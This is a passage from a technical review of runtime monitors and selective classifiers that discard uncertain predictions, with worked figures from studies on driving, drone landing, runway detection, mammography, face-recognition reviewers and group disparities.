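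The loss of availability rose so much because the first alarm ended the run. If false alarms hit 6.5% of frames at random, the chance of completing 220 frames without one would be 0.935 to the power of 220, or less than one in a million. A check that runs on many frames a second needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one that runs on a single scan, unless the system can recover from a brief interruption.

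The simulated car stopped instantly and never started again, so the 80% figure is too high for a car that could drive on after a few seconds. The monitor prevented four of only about eight accidents, so the true share it can prevent could be well above or below half.

### When a discard makes a drone less safe

In a second example from the same paper, discarding a prediction can directly cause harm. A drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system looks for circular areas with no roads or buildings. The monitor examines each area again at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a road or building. If no area remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

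Guerin and colleagues tested this on 420 aerial images, most of them with added disturbances such as fog or motion blur. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they scored each proposed landing area separately, but only 34% (a safety gain of 0.108 out of a total hazard of 0.320) when they scored the place where the drone actually came down. Rejecting a good landing area may leave the drone with a worse one or make it use its parachute over a busy road, so the monitor made the landing more dangerous in some images.

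Extra caution can cause accidents, although people often assume it causes only delay or inconvenience. If the fallback is dangerous, as it may be for any aircraft, evaluators have to count the accidents it causes as well as those the classifier causes.

### Recognising unfamiliar images or catching errors

Earlier researchers mostly tested whether monitors could recognise unfamiliar images. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 data sets. One monitor examined the image, one the values inside the network and one the output. The images included new categories, noise, sensor failures, changes such as snow or fog, and deliberate attacks.

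The main measure was a correlation between the monitor's alarms and the truth. It is 1 for perfect detection, 0 for guessing and −1 if every judgement is wrong. Most results were near 0, and Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Exceptions included the monitor that examined the image, which scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in dense fog.

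This result is now of historical interest. The classifier was LeNet, a small network with about 100,000 parameters. Badly chosen thresholds may also explain part of the failure, because in some tests a monitor raised an alarm on almost every familiar image.

The correlation also measured how well the monitors recognised unfamiliar images, not how well they caught errors. A separate test on familiar images was more relevant to practical use because it counted a cancelled correct classification as a failure. On traffic signs, the correlation was 0.96 for the classifier alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. The monitors cancelled so many correct classifications that the combined system performed worse than the classifier alone.

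In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors on 27 data sets with each of two networks. They ranked the monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar images, which is the usual standard, and by how well they caught the network's errors. The rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of values inside the network during training, caught clearly more errors than the other monitors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose by the usual standard could therefore have missed the monitor that caught the most errors.

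Engineers normally fit a monitor to all of the classifier's training images, but the same paper argues that including the misclassified ones teaches the monitor to accept inputs similar to known errors. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. Average precision stayed at 68%, although a statistical test showed a slight decline.

The main reason to use monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs is now precaution. If nobody has tested a system in fog, a cautious engineer may want to reject all foggy images, even those the system would get right. A study of aircraft landing by a team that includes Guérin shows how many correct predictions are lost this way.

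### Finding the runway

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a system that locates the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network designed for fast processing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. A predicted box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box.

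They combined three kinds of monitor, each aimed at a different source of error:

- The flight-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angle lie within the range for which engineers designed the system. For example, the aircraft must be within three nautical miles of the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees.
- The image-statistics monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and the amount of detail, and rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training.
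- The internal-values monitor looks at the detector's last layer and rejects a detection whose values fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202, so the detector was wrong on about one image in five. The paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of runways. Since every image contains exactly one runway, at least 21.9% of images should count as wrong, which does not quite match the residual hazard. The published measures are fractions of all images, and the last two columns convert them into shares.

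| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Conditions and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| Conditions and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
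| Statistics and internal values | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems. The shares also suggest that two of the monitors barely beat random discarding. Their leads of one to three percentage points could be due to chance, because the test set contained only about 450 errors. Only the internal-values monitor clearly separated wrong predictions from correct ones.

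The internal-values monitor alone reduced the error rate among kept predictions from 20.2% to 18.1% and discarded 11% of images. Adding the other two monitors reduced the error rate only slightly further, to 17.7%, but increased the share of images discarded to 41%.

Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary, because the safety gain of a combination comes close to the sum of the separate gains. However, monitors that discarded images at random would show the same pattern. If three such monitors worked independently and caught 23%, 20% and 20% of errors, together they would catch about 51%, compared with 48% for the actual combination.

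The flight-conditions monitor enforces the limits within which engineers designed and tested the system, a reason for using it that these figures don't reflect. A safety authority may require those limits even if the detector is also right outside them, in which case complying means losing those correct predictions.

### Fog, blur and noise

The researchers then damaged the same images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and tested the image-statistics and internal-values monitors again. The changes did not affect the flight data, so the flight-conditions monitor could not detect them. The last two columns each give the share of errors caught, then the share of correct predictions lost.

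| Damage | Error rate without a monitor | Image statistics | Internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small change | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Fog, light | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, dense | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Noise, light | 32% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Noise, heavy | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

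The paper describes the safety gains of the image-statistics monitor as strong. In several tests the monitor left no residual hazard, but only because it discarded every image. In six of the 15 tests, it discarded a larger share of the correct predictions than of the errors.

Comparing images with the same damage is a harsh test, since the monitor is mainly meant to tell damaged images from clean ones. If half of all images were clean and half had heavy noise, the monitor would catch 84% of errors and lose 34% of correct predictions. With light noise instead, it would catch 69% and lose 56%, because the detector still gets most of the noisy images right. The monitor is therefore most useful when the damage it recognises also causes the detector to make many errors.

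The internal-values monitor did badly on noisy images, probably because it examines only the boxes that the detector draws. If noise keeps the detector from finding any runway, the monitor has nothing to examine and accepts the error.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate for abnormal images is acceptable because such conditions are rare. This is reasonable for a broken camera, but harder to accept for fog, because an airport may have fog for hours and the detector was still right on 71% of the images with dense fog.

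### A monitor that explains itself in rules

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) wanted a monitor whose decisions people could understand. Their fuzzy monitor groups driving conditions around typical examples, such as a clear night on a city street with low contrast. It is "fuzzy" because a set of conditions can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. For each group, the monitor learns a rule that predicts whether the object detector will miss something.

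The researchers used the YOLOv5x6 detector on street photographs from BDD100k, a large driving dataset. The monitor found ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable. The researchers excluded those two from the conditions in which the car may drive, then tested several monitors on new images from the permitted conditions.

The paper uses two error counts. One includes every image with a missed object, and the other includes only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The published fractions are inconsistent, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but they don't. The figures fit whole numbers of images if the paper divided some results by all 2,626 validation images and others by the roughly 2,293 within the permitted conditions. The table uses the smaller number as the denominator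 throughout. Each cell gives the share of errors caught, followed by the share of correct predictions lost.

| Monitor | All missed objects | Dangerous misses only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% / 49% | 40% / 50% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% / 40% | 38% / 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% / 45% | 23% / 46% |
| Neural network | 7% / 9% | 85% / 77% |
| Fuzzy | 4% / 3% | 0% / 4% |

None of the monitors was clearly better than random discarding. The column for dangerous misses is based on only about 13 images (10 for the random monitor), so even the neural network's eight-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

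The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, and it preserved availability mainly because it rarely raised an alarm. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that it increased safety more than existing monitors while preserving availability. They explain the low safety gain by noting that the permitted conditions already exclude the worst cases. That leaves little hazard to remove, but it does not explain why the monitor removed none of it. The rules may still help engineers decide where a car should drive, which is a different use from catching individual errors.

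### What recorded images and simulations leave out

Most of these tests treat each image as a separate case. Ferreira and colleagues showed their images in random order, and Dario and colleagues judged every image independently. A real camera sends a sequence of nearly identical frames, and the system's response often depends on several of them.

In an example from Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car scenario, the car's tracking software remembers objects from earlier frames and loses one only after nine misses in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. The 14 misses take 1.4 seconds at ten frames a second, the rate used in their safety calculation.

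A single miss is therefore harmless, but 14 in a row are dangerous. If the detector missed the car in 23% of frames and each miss were independent, the chance of missing it in 14 given frames would be about one in a billion. But whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as glare or an odd shape, is usually still there in the next. The real chance could therefore be much higher, and a test on shuffled images cannot estimate it. To deal with this, Salvi and colleagues assume in their safety case that every missed stopped car causes a crash. This is cautious, but it leaves no way to measure how much a monitor would help.

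Discards come in runs for the same reason. Suppose two monitors each lose 20% of correct predictions. One spreads its discards evenly, so the system waits a fraction of a second for the next frame. The other discards everything for 12 minutes of every hour. A railway controller would tolerate the first monitor's short gaps but shut the component down during the second's long ones. An aircraft with the second monitor might have no runway detection for an entire approach.

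Bad weather also affects many vehicles at once. If their fallback is a shared team of remote operators, the discarded cases arrive together, and a team that can handle the average load may be far too small. Measuring this would require operating logs that record when each discard happened and how long each run of discards lasted.

The simulations and image tests also don't account for people switching the monitor off. In the landing study, the detector had been right about roughly three quarters of the images that the three monitors rejected, even when the images were undamaged. Salvi and colleagues note that frequent false alarms in a car would often require the driver to take over. A driver or pilot who finds most interruptions pointless has a reason to disable the monitor. Switching it off half the time would halve the share of errors it catches, provided that errors are equally common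 when it is on and off. The loss would be greater if people switched it off mainly in fog or heavy rain, when it interrupts most often and the detector makes more mistakes.

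## Studies of the people who take over discarded cases

When a check discards a correct prediction, the fallback at best reaches the same answer after extra reading time, a delay or another test, and at worst a person replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

### The error rate of classifier and fallback together

With the earlier symbols (e for the base error rate, c for the share of errors caught, d for the fraction discarded and f for the fallback's error rate on the discarded cases), the error rate of the whole system is:

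system error rate = e·(1 − c) + d·f

In the running example, the check misses 25 errors and sends 2,175 cases to a reviewer. The table compares a reviewer who is right on 98% of these cases with one who is right on 90%, assuming that each is equally accurate whether or not the classifier was right.

| Per 10,000 predictions | Reviewer 98% right | Reviewer 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the check missed | 25 | 25 |
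| Classifier errors that the reviewer also gets wrong | 10 | 48 |
| Correct predictions that the reviewer turns into errors | 34 | 170 |
| Total errors | 69 | 243 |
| System error rate | 0.7% | 2.4% |

Both systems have error rates below the classifier's 5% but well above the 0.32% among the kept predictions. With the weaker reviewer, 170 of the 243 errors are in cases that the classifier got right.

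Real reviewers may do better on one group of cases than on the other. Let w be the reviewer's error rate where the classifier was wrong, r the rate where it was right, and l the share of correct predictions lost. Then:

system error rate = e·(1 − c) + e·c·w + (1 − e)·l·r

The last term is the harm from losing correct predictions. In the example, it covers 1,700 cases and the middle term covers 475, so a change of one percentage point in r has 3.6 times the effect of the same change in w. A study that measures only how many errors reviewers correct therefore leaves out the larger group of cases.

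### Breast screening: referring the uncertain scans

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each set of X-ray images independently, and a consensus conference discusses any case that either finds suspicious. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used 1.2 million past examinations from eight sites to simulate a classifier that decides only the clear cases. The classifier scores each examination for suspicion of cancer. It clears examinations below a lower threshold as normal, flags those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist.

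The main test used data from two sites that were not used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match a real screening population. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of normal examinations cleared. The four combined systems differ only in the lower threshold.

| | Normal examinations cleared without a radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity |
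|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Classifier alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Combined | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Combined (main setting) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Combined | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Combined | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The classifier was worse than the average radiologist, yet the main combination beat both. Between the first and last combined rows, radiologists took over another 29.3% of normal examinations, all of which the classifier would have cleared correctly. Specificity fell by 1.9 points, so the radiologists raised a false alarm on about one in 15 of these examinations.

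In return, sensitivity rises by 2.7 points. At the rate of 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women reported in a later German study, 10,000 women would need about 2,900 more readings. Those readings would flag one or two more cancers and produce about 190 more false alarms for the consensus conference to sort out.

Leibig and colleagues don't publish the share of errors caught or the share of correct predictions lost. For normal examinations, the share of correct predictions lost can be calculated from the table. The classifier alone cleared 91.3% of these examinations, and in the main combination it still cleared 63.0%, so the check lost 31% of its correct predictions. Estimating the share of errors caught requires an assumption. The researchers set the upper threshold to give false alarms on 2% of normal examinations in their tuning data. If it did the same at the new sites, the check cut the classifier's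 false alarms from 8.7% to 2% of normal examinations, which means it caught 77% of them.

Under the same assumption, the radiologists would have raised false alarms on about 11% of the normal examinations referred to them, compared with 6.6% of all normal examinations. Examinations that are hard for the classifier seem to be harder for people too.

The simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary practice, without the classifier. It assumed they would accept every confident answer from the software, and it left out cancers that both readers had missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work.

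### What happened in live use

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed a later version of the software at 12 German sites. The study covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged some examinations as normal, and if a radiologist cleared one that the software had rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again.

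After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, was about the same (37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without). Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the groups were not randomly assigned, and the comparison depends on how well the adjustment removed differences between them.

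The radiologists behaved differently than the simulation had assumed, accepting fewer than half of the warnings they saw (1,077 of 2,233). The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but these counts don't show how many of the rejected warnings were right.

People also overruled many of the "normal" tags. In the group screened with the software, 154,891 women had this tag. The consensus conference discussed 8,032 of them and recalled 1,905, of whom 20 had cancer. If the software had cleared these women without a reader, it would have missed 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled this scenario for the whole programme, detection stayed 16.7% higher than in ordinary screening, and recalls fell by 15%.

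Neither share can be calculated here because the counts cover only cancers found at screening, so a "normal" result looks correct even when everyone missed the woman's cancer.

### CoDoC: deferring where the clinician is more likely to be right

A low confidence score shows that the classifier may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a system that compares the classifier with the clinician. It learns from past cases that include the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the classifier or the clinician does better, given a chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity, and it defers to the clinician only where the clinician does better.

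CoDoC smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases do not determine the thresholds. With plenty of past cases, it gave nearly the same results as the simpler threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used, but smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases.

The largest breast-screening test used past records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

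| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

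Detection with the last system was at least as high as with two readers, and the system used a third as many readings. The abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

These results only set limits on the share of correct predictions lost and the share of errors caught. These limits assume that the classifier inside CoDoC used the same threshold as the classifier alone. The classifier alone was wrong on about 1,700 women. In the third row, CoDoC discarded about 3,880 predictions, so at least 2,180 of them were correct. The combined system made about 660 fewer errors than the classifier alone, so at least 660 of the discarded predictions were wrong. The check therefore lost between 9% and 13% of correct predictions and caught at least 39% of errors.

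A second test shows that deferring cases can bring little benefit. It applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to select patients for a laboratory tuberculosis test, with X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC improved three of the systems. One of the three gained 1.7 points of specificity by sending about one case in four to a radiologist, so radiologists had to read at least 16 X-rays for each unnecessary laboratory test avoided.

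The two most accurate systems gained nothing from deferring cases to radiologists. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even then, the results barely improved. The radiologists did not outperform the software by enough in any part of these systems' confidence scales to make deferring worthwhile.

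CoDoC's results, which appeared in a journal in 2023, are based on decisions that clinicians had already made, as are those of the German simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography classifier, without CoDoC, at 12 British sites. The software ran on 9,266 live cases without influencing care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold, a problem that a hospital using CoDoC would also face.

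### Cell images and orthopaedic notes

Some studies of referral do not involve any reviewers. In the cervical-cell study discussed earlier, Albzour and Lam report how many predictions their systems could keep before the first error, but not the share of errors caught or the share of correct predictions lost. At that point every error has been caught by definition, and the losses can be calculated from the counts. The pair of networks made 25 errors on 917 images and could keep 72.8% of its predictions. It discarded about 249, including 224 correct ones, and so lost 25% of its correct predictions. The better network alone would have lost 81%.

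The pair of networks was tested without a reviewer, but the formula gives the accuracy one would need. If a cell specialist were wrong on 10% of the 249 discarded images, the system would make 25 errors, as many as the networks make unaided. Referral would therefore reduce errors only if the specialist were more than 90% accurate on these images, which are the most doubtful ones. The threshold also comes from the test labels, a weakness shared with the benchmark results. Nearly three quarters of the images show abnormal cells, whereas most cells in real screening are normal, so the workload would differ too.

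*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts doctors' notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six diagnostic categories. A check discards a prediction if the classifier's confidence is low, the symptoms in the note do not support the diagnosis, or the language of the note raises the risk of error. On 5,000 notes, the classifier made about 1,425 errors. The check discarded 1,385 predictions, of which 861 were wrong.

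The paper reports that the full check caught 60.4% of errors, a measure it calls "unsafe accepted error reduction". It doesn't directly report the share of correct predictions lost, but this can be calculated as 524 of 3,575, or 14.7%. The full check did better on both measures than a version that uses confidence alone and discards fewer predictions, which caught 48% of errors and lost 16% of correct predictions.

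Ali and colleagues then suppose that reviewers would correct 70% of the 861 discarded errors, or about 603, a figure they label hypothetical. This leaves out the 524 correct predictions that the same reviewers would see. If reviewers were right on 70% of those too, they would introduce 157 new errors and cancel about a quarter of the benefit. The system error rate would then be 19.6%, compared with 16.4% if they introduced no errors and 28.5% without the check.

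The base error rate is in doubt. The classifier was right on 87.9% of the full test data but on only 71.5% of these 5,000 notes, which the researchers say they drew at random from it. That gap is too large to be due to chance. If the higher accuracy is the true one, and the shares of wrong and of correct predictions that are discarded stay the same, only 36% of discarded predictions would be wrong, rather than 62%, and reviewers would spend most of their time on notes that the classifier had right.

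### An eye-screening system that returns no result

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives its result without a specialist. In its pivotal trial (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018), 900 people with diabetes had their eyes photographed at primary care clinics in the United States. The system detected 87.2% of cases of more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the people without disease that advanced. It could analyse the images of 96.1% of participants.

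The system made no prediction for the other 3.9%, so the two shares do not apply to them. These people still need a fallback, such as new photographs or a visit to an eye specialist. At that rate, a programme that screens 10,000 people would have about 390 such cases, and the sensitivity and specificity above do not include them. The section on reporting practice explains how a report should count inconclusive results.

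### Reviewers and the errors of face recognition

Many organisations have staff check an algorithm's decisions who, unlike clinical specialists, have no training. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of faces. Face-recognition software gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold improves security because fewer strangers are matched by mistake.

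Each volunteer judged 12 pairs chosen with one of four commercial algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would match at some security setting, with three pairs from each of three bands of settings. Settings in the lowest band falsely match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and those in the highest band between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The other three pairs each showed the same person twice. The volunteers did not know the algorithm's results.

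Participants wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. The share of errors they missed more than doubled, but detection fell only from 91.5% to 79%, not by more than half as the paper's discussion says. The few pairs of strangers that pass a strict software threshold are also harder for people to tell apart.

A stricter threshold is still worthwhile. Lowering the false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99% of the errors before anyone reviews them, and this far outweighs the reviewers' higher miss rate on the rest. But an organisation that measures its reviewers on easy errors will overestimate how many of the difficult ones they catch.

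The choice of algorithm also affected how often volunteers accepted false matches. In the highest band, the published statistics imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst, even though all four algorithms were similarly accurate on their own.

The volunteers did worst on the pairs that the software had right. They recognised only 67% of the true pairs, counting "not sure" as a rejection. Suppose the software matches 1,000 people and ten of the matches are false. Reviewers who performed like the volunteers would stop about eight of the ten false matches and turn away about 327 of the 990 people with genuine matches. Reviewers may turn away fewer people in practice, because the researchers picked the least similar true pairs, and because three quarters of the test pairs were different people, which may have encouraged the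 answer "different".

These reviewers checked matches that the software had accepted, whereas a fallback receives the predictions that a classifier's check discarded, so the results are only indirect evidence about discarded cases. But the results do undermine the assumption that people's mistakes are independent of the machine's. With reviewers like these, w rises as the errors become harder, and r can be larger than w.

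### Telling reviewers that the system is unsure

A reviewer who knows that a case was referred because the software was uncertain might look more carefully, or might expect a problem and find one that isn't there. With the German software, radiologists read the referred examinations without seeing whether the classifier had labelled them suspicious or unclear, and any warning appears only after their first decision. Leibig and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid biasing the radiologists. Neither the German studies nor the face-recognition study compared reviewers who knew the software was uncertain with reviewers who did not, so the size and direction of any effect remain unknown.

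*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 study with 22 readers, provides some evidence about reviewers who see the software's opinion. It replaced the second human reader with software and let people settle the disagreements. After arbitration, sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, within the study's allowed margins. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it unreliable because it raised too many alarms over calcium deposits. Reviewers with such doubts may catch more of the software's mistakes but may also dismiss more of its correct warnings.

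### Workload

The number of discarded cases is a poor measure of the time needed to review them. In the German rollout, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. The tagged examinations made up 59% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time, so removing them would save less time than their number suggests. At 67 seconds each, the 2,175 discards in the running example would take about 40 hours to review, including 32 hours on predictions that were already correct. Eisemann and colleagues could not time radiologists working without the software, so the tag may have sped up the reading or may only have marked the easy cases.

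In their 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière concluded that systems that sort examinations before reading consistently halve radiologists' workload without reducing detection, but that replacing the second reader with software may only shift work to the people who resolve disagreements. They recommend that studies report the net number of human readings alongside sensitivity and recall rates.

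The British GEMINI trial directly measured the work that extra reviews require. In one part of the trial, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), software checked for cancers that routine reading had missed and sent 1,345 women's images, 12.4% of the total, to senior readers for another look. Here the software was checking people's decisions, but the tradeoff between extra reviews and errors found is the same as when people review a classifier's discarded cases. The senior readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 122 cases reviewed. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, and the readers rejected over half of the software's suggestions after looking at the women's earlier images.

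The researchers also simulated a stricter threshold, which would have sent 896 cases to the senior readers and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the last cancer therefore took another 449 reviews, nearly four times the average per cancer. A screening programme short of senior readers has to decide whether they would find more cancers by spending that time on something else.

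## Audits by class and group: whose correct predictions are lost

People whose predictions are discarded face delays and extra tests. A check that loses a modest share of correct predictions on average may still lose most of the correct predictions for a rare class, or for a group on which the classifier is less confident.

### Why the average can look low

Suppose the 10,000 predictions in the running example come from two groups, A and B. Group B is much smaller, and the classifier is less accurate on it. The same threshold applies to both groups.

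| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 8,700 | 800 | 9,500 |
| Correct predictions discarded | 1,140 | 560 | 1,700 |
| Wrong predictions | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong predictions discarded | 290 | 185 | 475 |
| Share of correct predictions lost | 13.1% | 70% | 17.9% |
| Share of errors caught | 96.7% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Error rate among kept predictions | 0.13% | 5.9% | 0.32% |

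The overall share of correct predictions lost is the average of the two groups' shares, weighted by each group's number of correct predictions. Group B has only 8.4% of the correct predictions, so even if the check discarded every prediction in group B, the overall share lost would rise only from 17.9% to 20.4%.

The predictions the check keeps are also less accurate for group B. About one in 17 is wrong, compared with one in 757 for group A.

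A check that discards uncertain predictions can affect some groups more than others without anyone intending it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, points out that a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so the check will discard more of the predictions about them.

### When discarding more makes a group's results worse

Much of the later work builds on *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). They trained image and language networks of the 2010s on five public data sets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. They defined each group by the right answer and whether the cue was present. The last column describes the group on which the classifier was least accurate before any discards.

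| Data | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy among kept predictions in the worst group, as the check discards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds, birds pasted onto new backgrounds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung or not | A support device such as a chest tube | Mixed |
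| CivilComments, online comments | Toxic or not | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | Whether one follows from the other | Words such as "nobody" | Rises slowly |

Discarding predictions raised average accuracy on all five data sets. On MultiNLI, discarding half of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In the X-ray data, the worst group was usually patients who had fluid around the lung but no device. These patients matter most to doctors because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

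On CelebA, the falling accuracy means that the check did worse than random discarding in the worst group, even as it improved the average.

Jones and colleagues also compared each check with a hypothetical one that keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions. The hypothetical check keeps the same share of correct predictions in every group, and likewise for wrong predictions. In the two-group example, it would leave an error rate of 1.5% among group B's kept predictions instead of 5.9%. The real checks did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones in the worst group.

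To explain these results, they gave each confidence score a plus sign if the prediction was correct and a minus sign if it was wrong. A check with threshold t discards predictions with signed scores between −t and t. Suppose a group's signed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred at 1, the classifier is right 84% of the time, and a threshold of 1 raises accuracy among kept predictions to 96%. If it is centred at −0.25, the classifier is right 40% of the time, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 32%, because more of the curve lies below −1 than above 1.

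The proof covers every symmetric distribution that is "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of its cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. For these distributions, if the classifier starts with at least 50% accuracy, accuracy among kept predictions never falls as the threshold rises, and if it starts below 50%, that accuracy never rises. The theorem does not apply to the worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-ray data. The classifier was right on more than half of each group, but the distributions were asymmetric, with a longer tail on the side of confident errors.

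### Sleep stages: 19 correct predictions kept out of 831

*COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in sleep recordings with a more elaborate check. A network assigns each 30 seconds of a brain-wave recording to one of five stages: awake, N1 (the lightest sleep), N2, N3 (the deepest) and REM. The check uses the outputs of this network and a second model to estimate the chance of an error. It is designed to keep as many predictions as possible, with at most 5% of those kept being wrong.

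The check met this target on 42,308 segments from 20 people, and 4.6% of the predictions it kept were wrong. The two shares for each true stage can be calculated from the published counts.

| True stage | Accuracy before discarding | Errors caught | Correct predictions lost | Error rate among kept predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 81% | 97% | 29% | 0.8% |
| N1 | 30% | 86% | 98% | 93% |
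| N2 | 75% | 93% | 21% | 2.8% |
| N3 | 93% | 71% | 33% | 3.0% |
| REM | 76% | 86% | 74% | 15% |
| All | 76% | 90% | 36% | 4.6% |

The check kept only 19 of the 831 correct predictions for N1. Because that stage is rare and the network seldom classified it correctly, these losses account for only 2.5 of the 36 percentage points in the bottom row. Discarding raised the error rate among N1 segments from 70% to 93%.

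Low accuracy cannot explain the result for REM, because the network was as accurate on REM as on N2. The check still discarded 74% of the correct predictions for REM, compared with 21% for N2. An audit that compared only the classifier's accuracy across stages would have missed this difference.

The uneven losses also distort summaries based on the kept predictions. REM made up 18% of the recordings, but at most 10% of the kept predictions were REM. A doctor who used the kept predictions to estimate a patient's REM sleep would get too low a figure.

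Discarding a rare class entirely can make a classifier look better. If the network discarded all the N1 segments and nothing else, its accuracy would rise from 76.0% to 79.3%.

Some of the N1 errors may be due to incorrect reference labels, since human experts agree on only about 83% of segments and find N1 particularly difficult. Song and colleagues intend a larger model to handle the discarded segments, but they have not tested one, so nobody knows how many of the lost predictions it would recover.

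### Equal coverage does not mean equal losses

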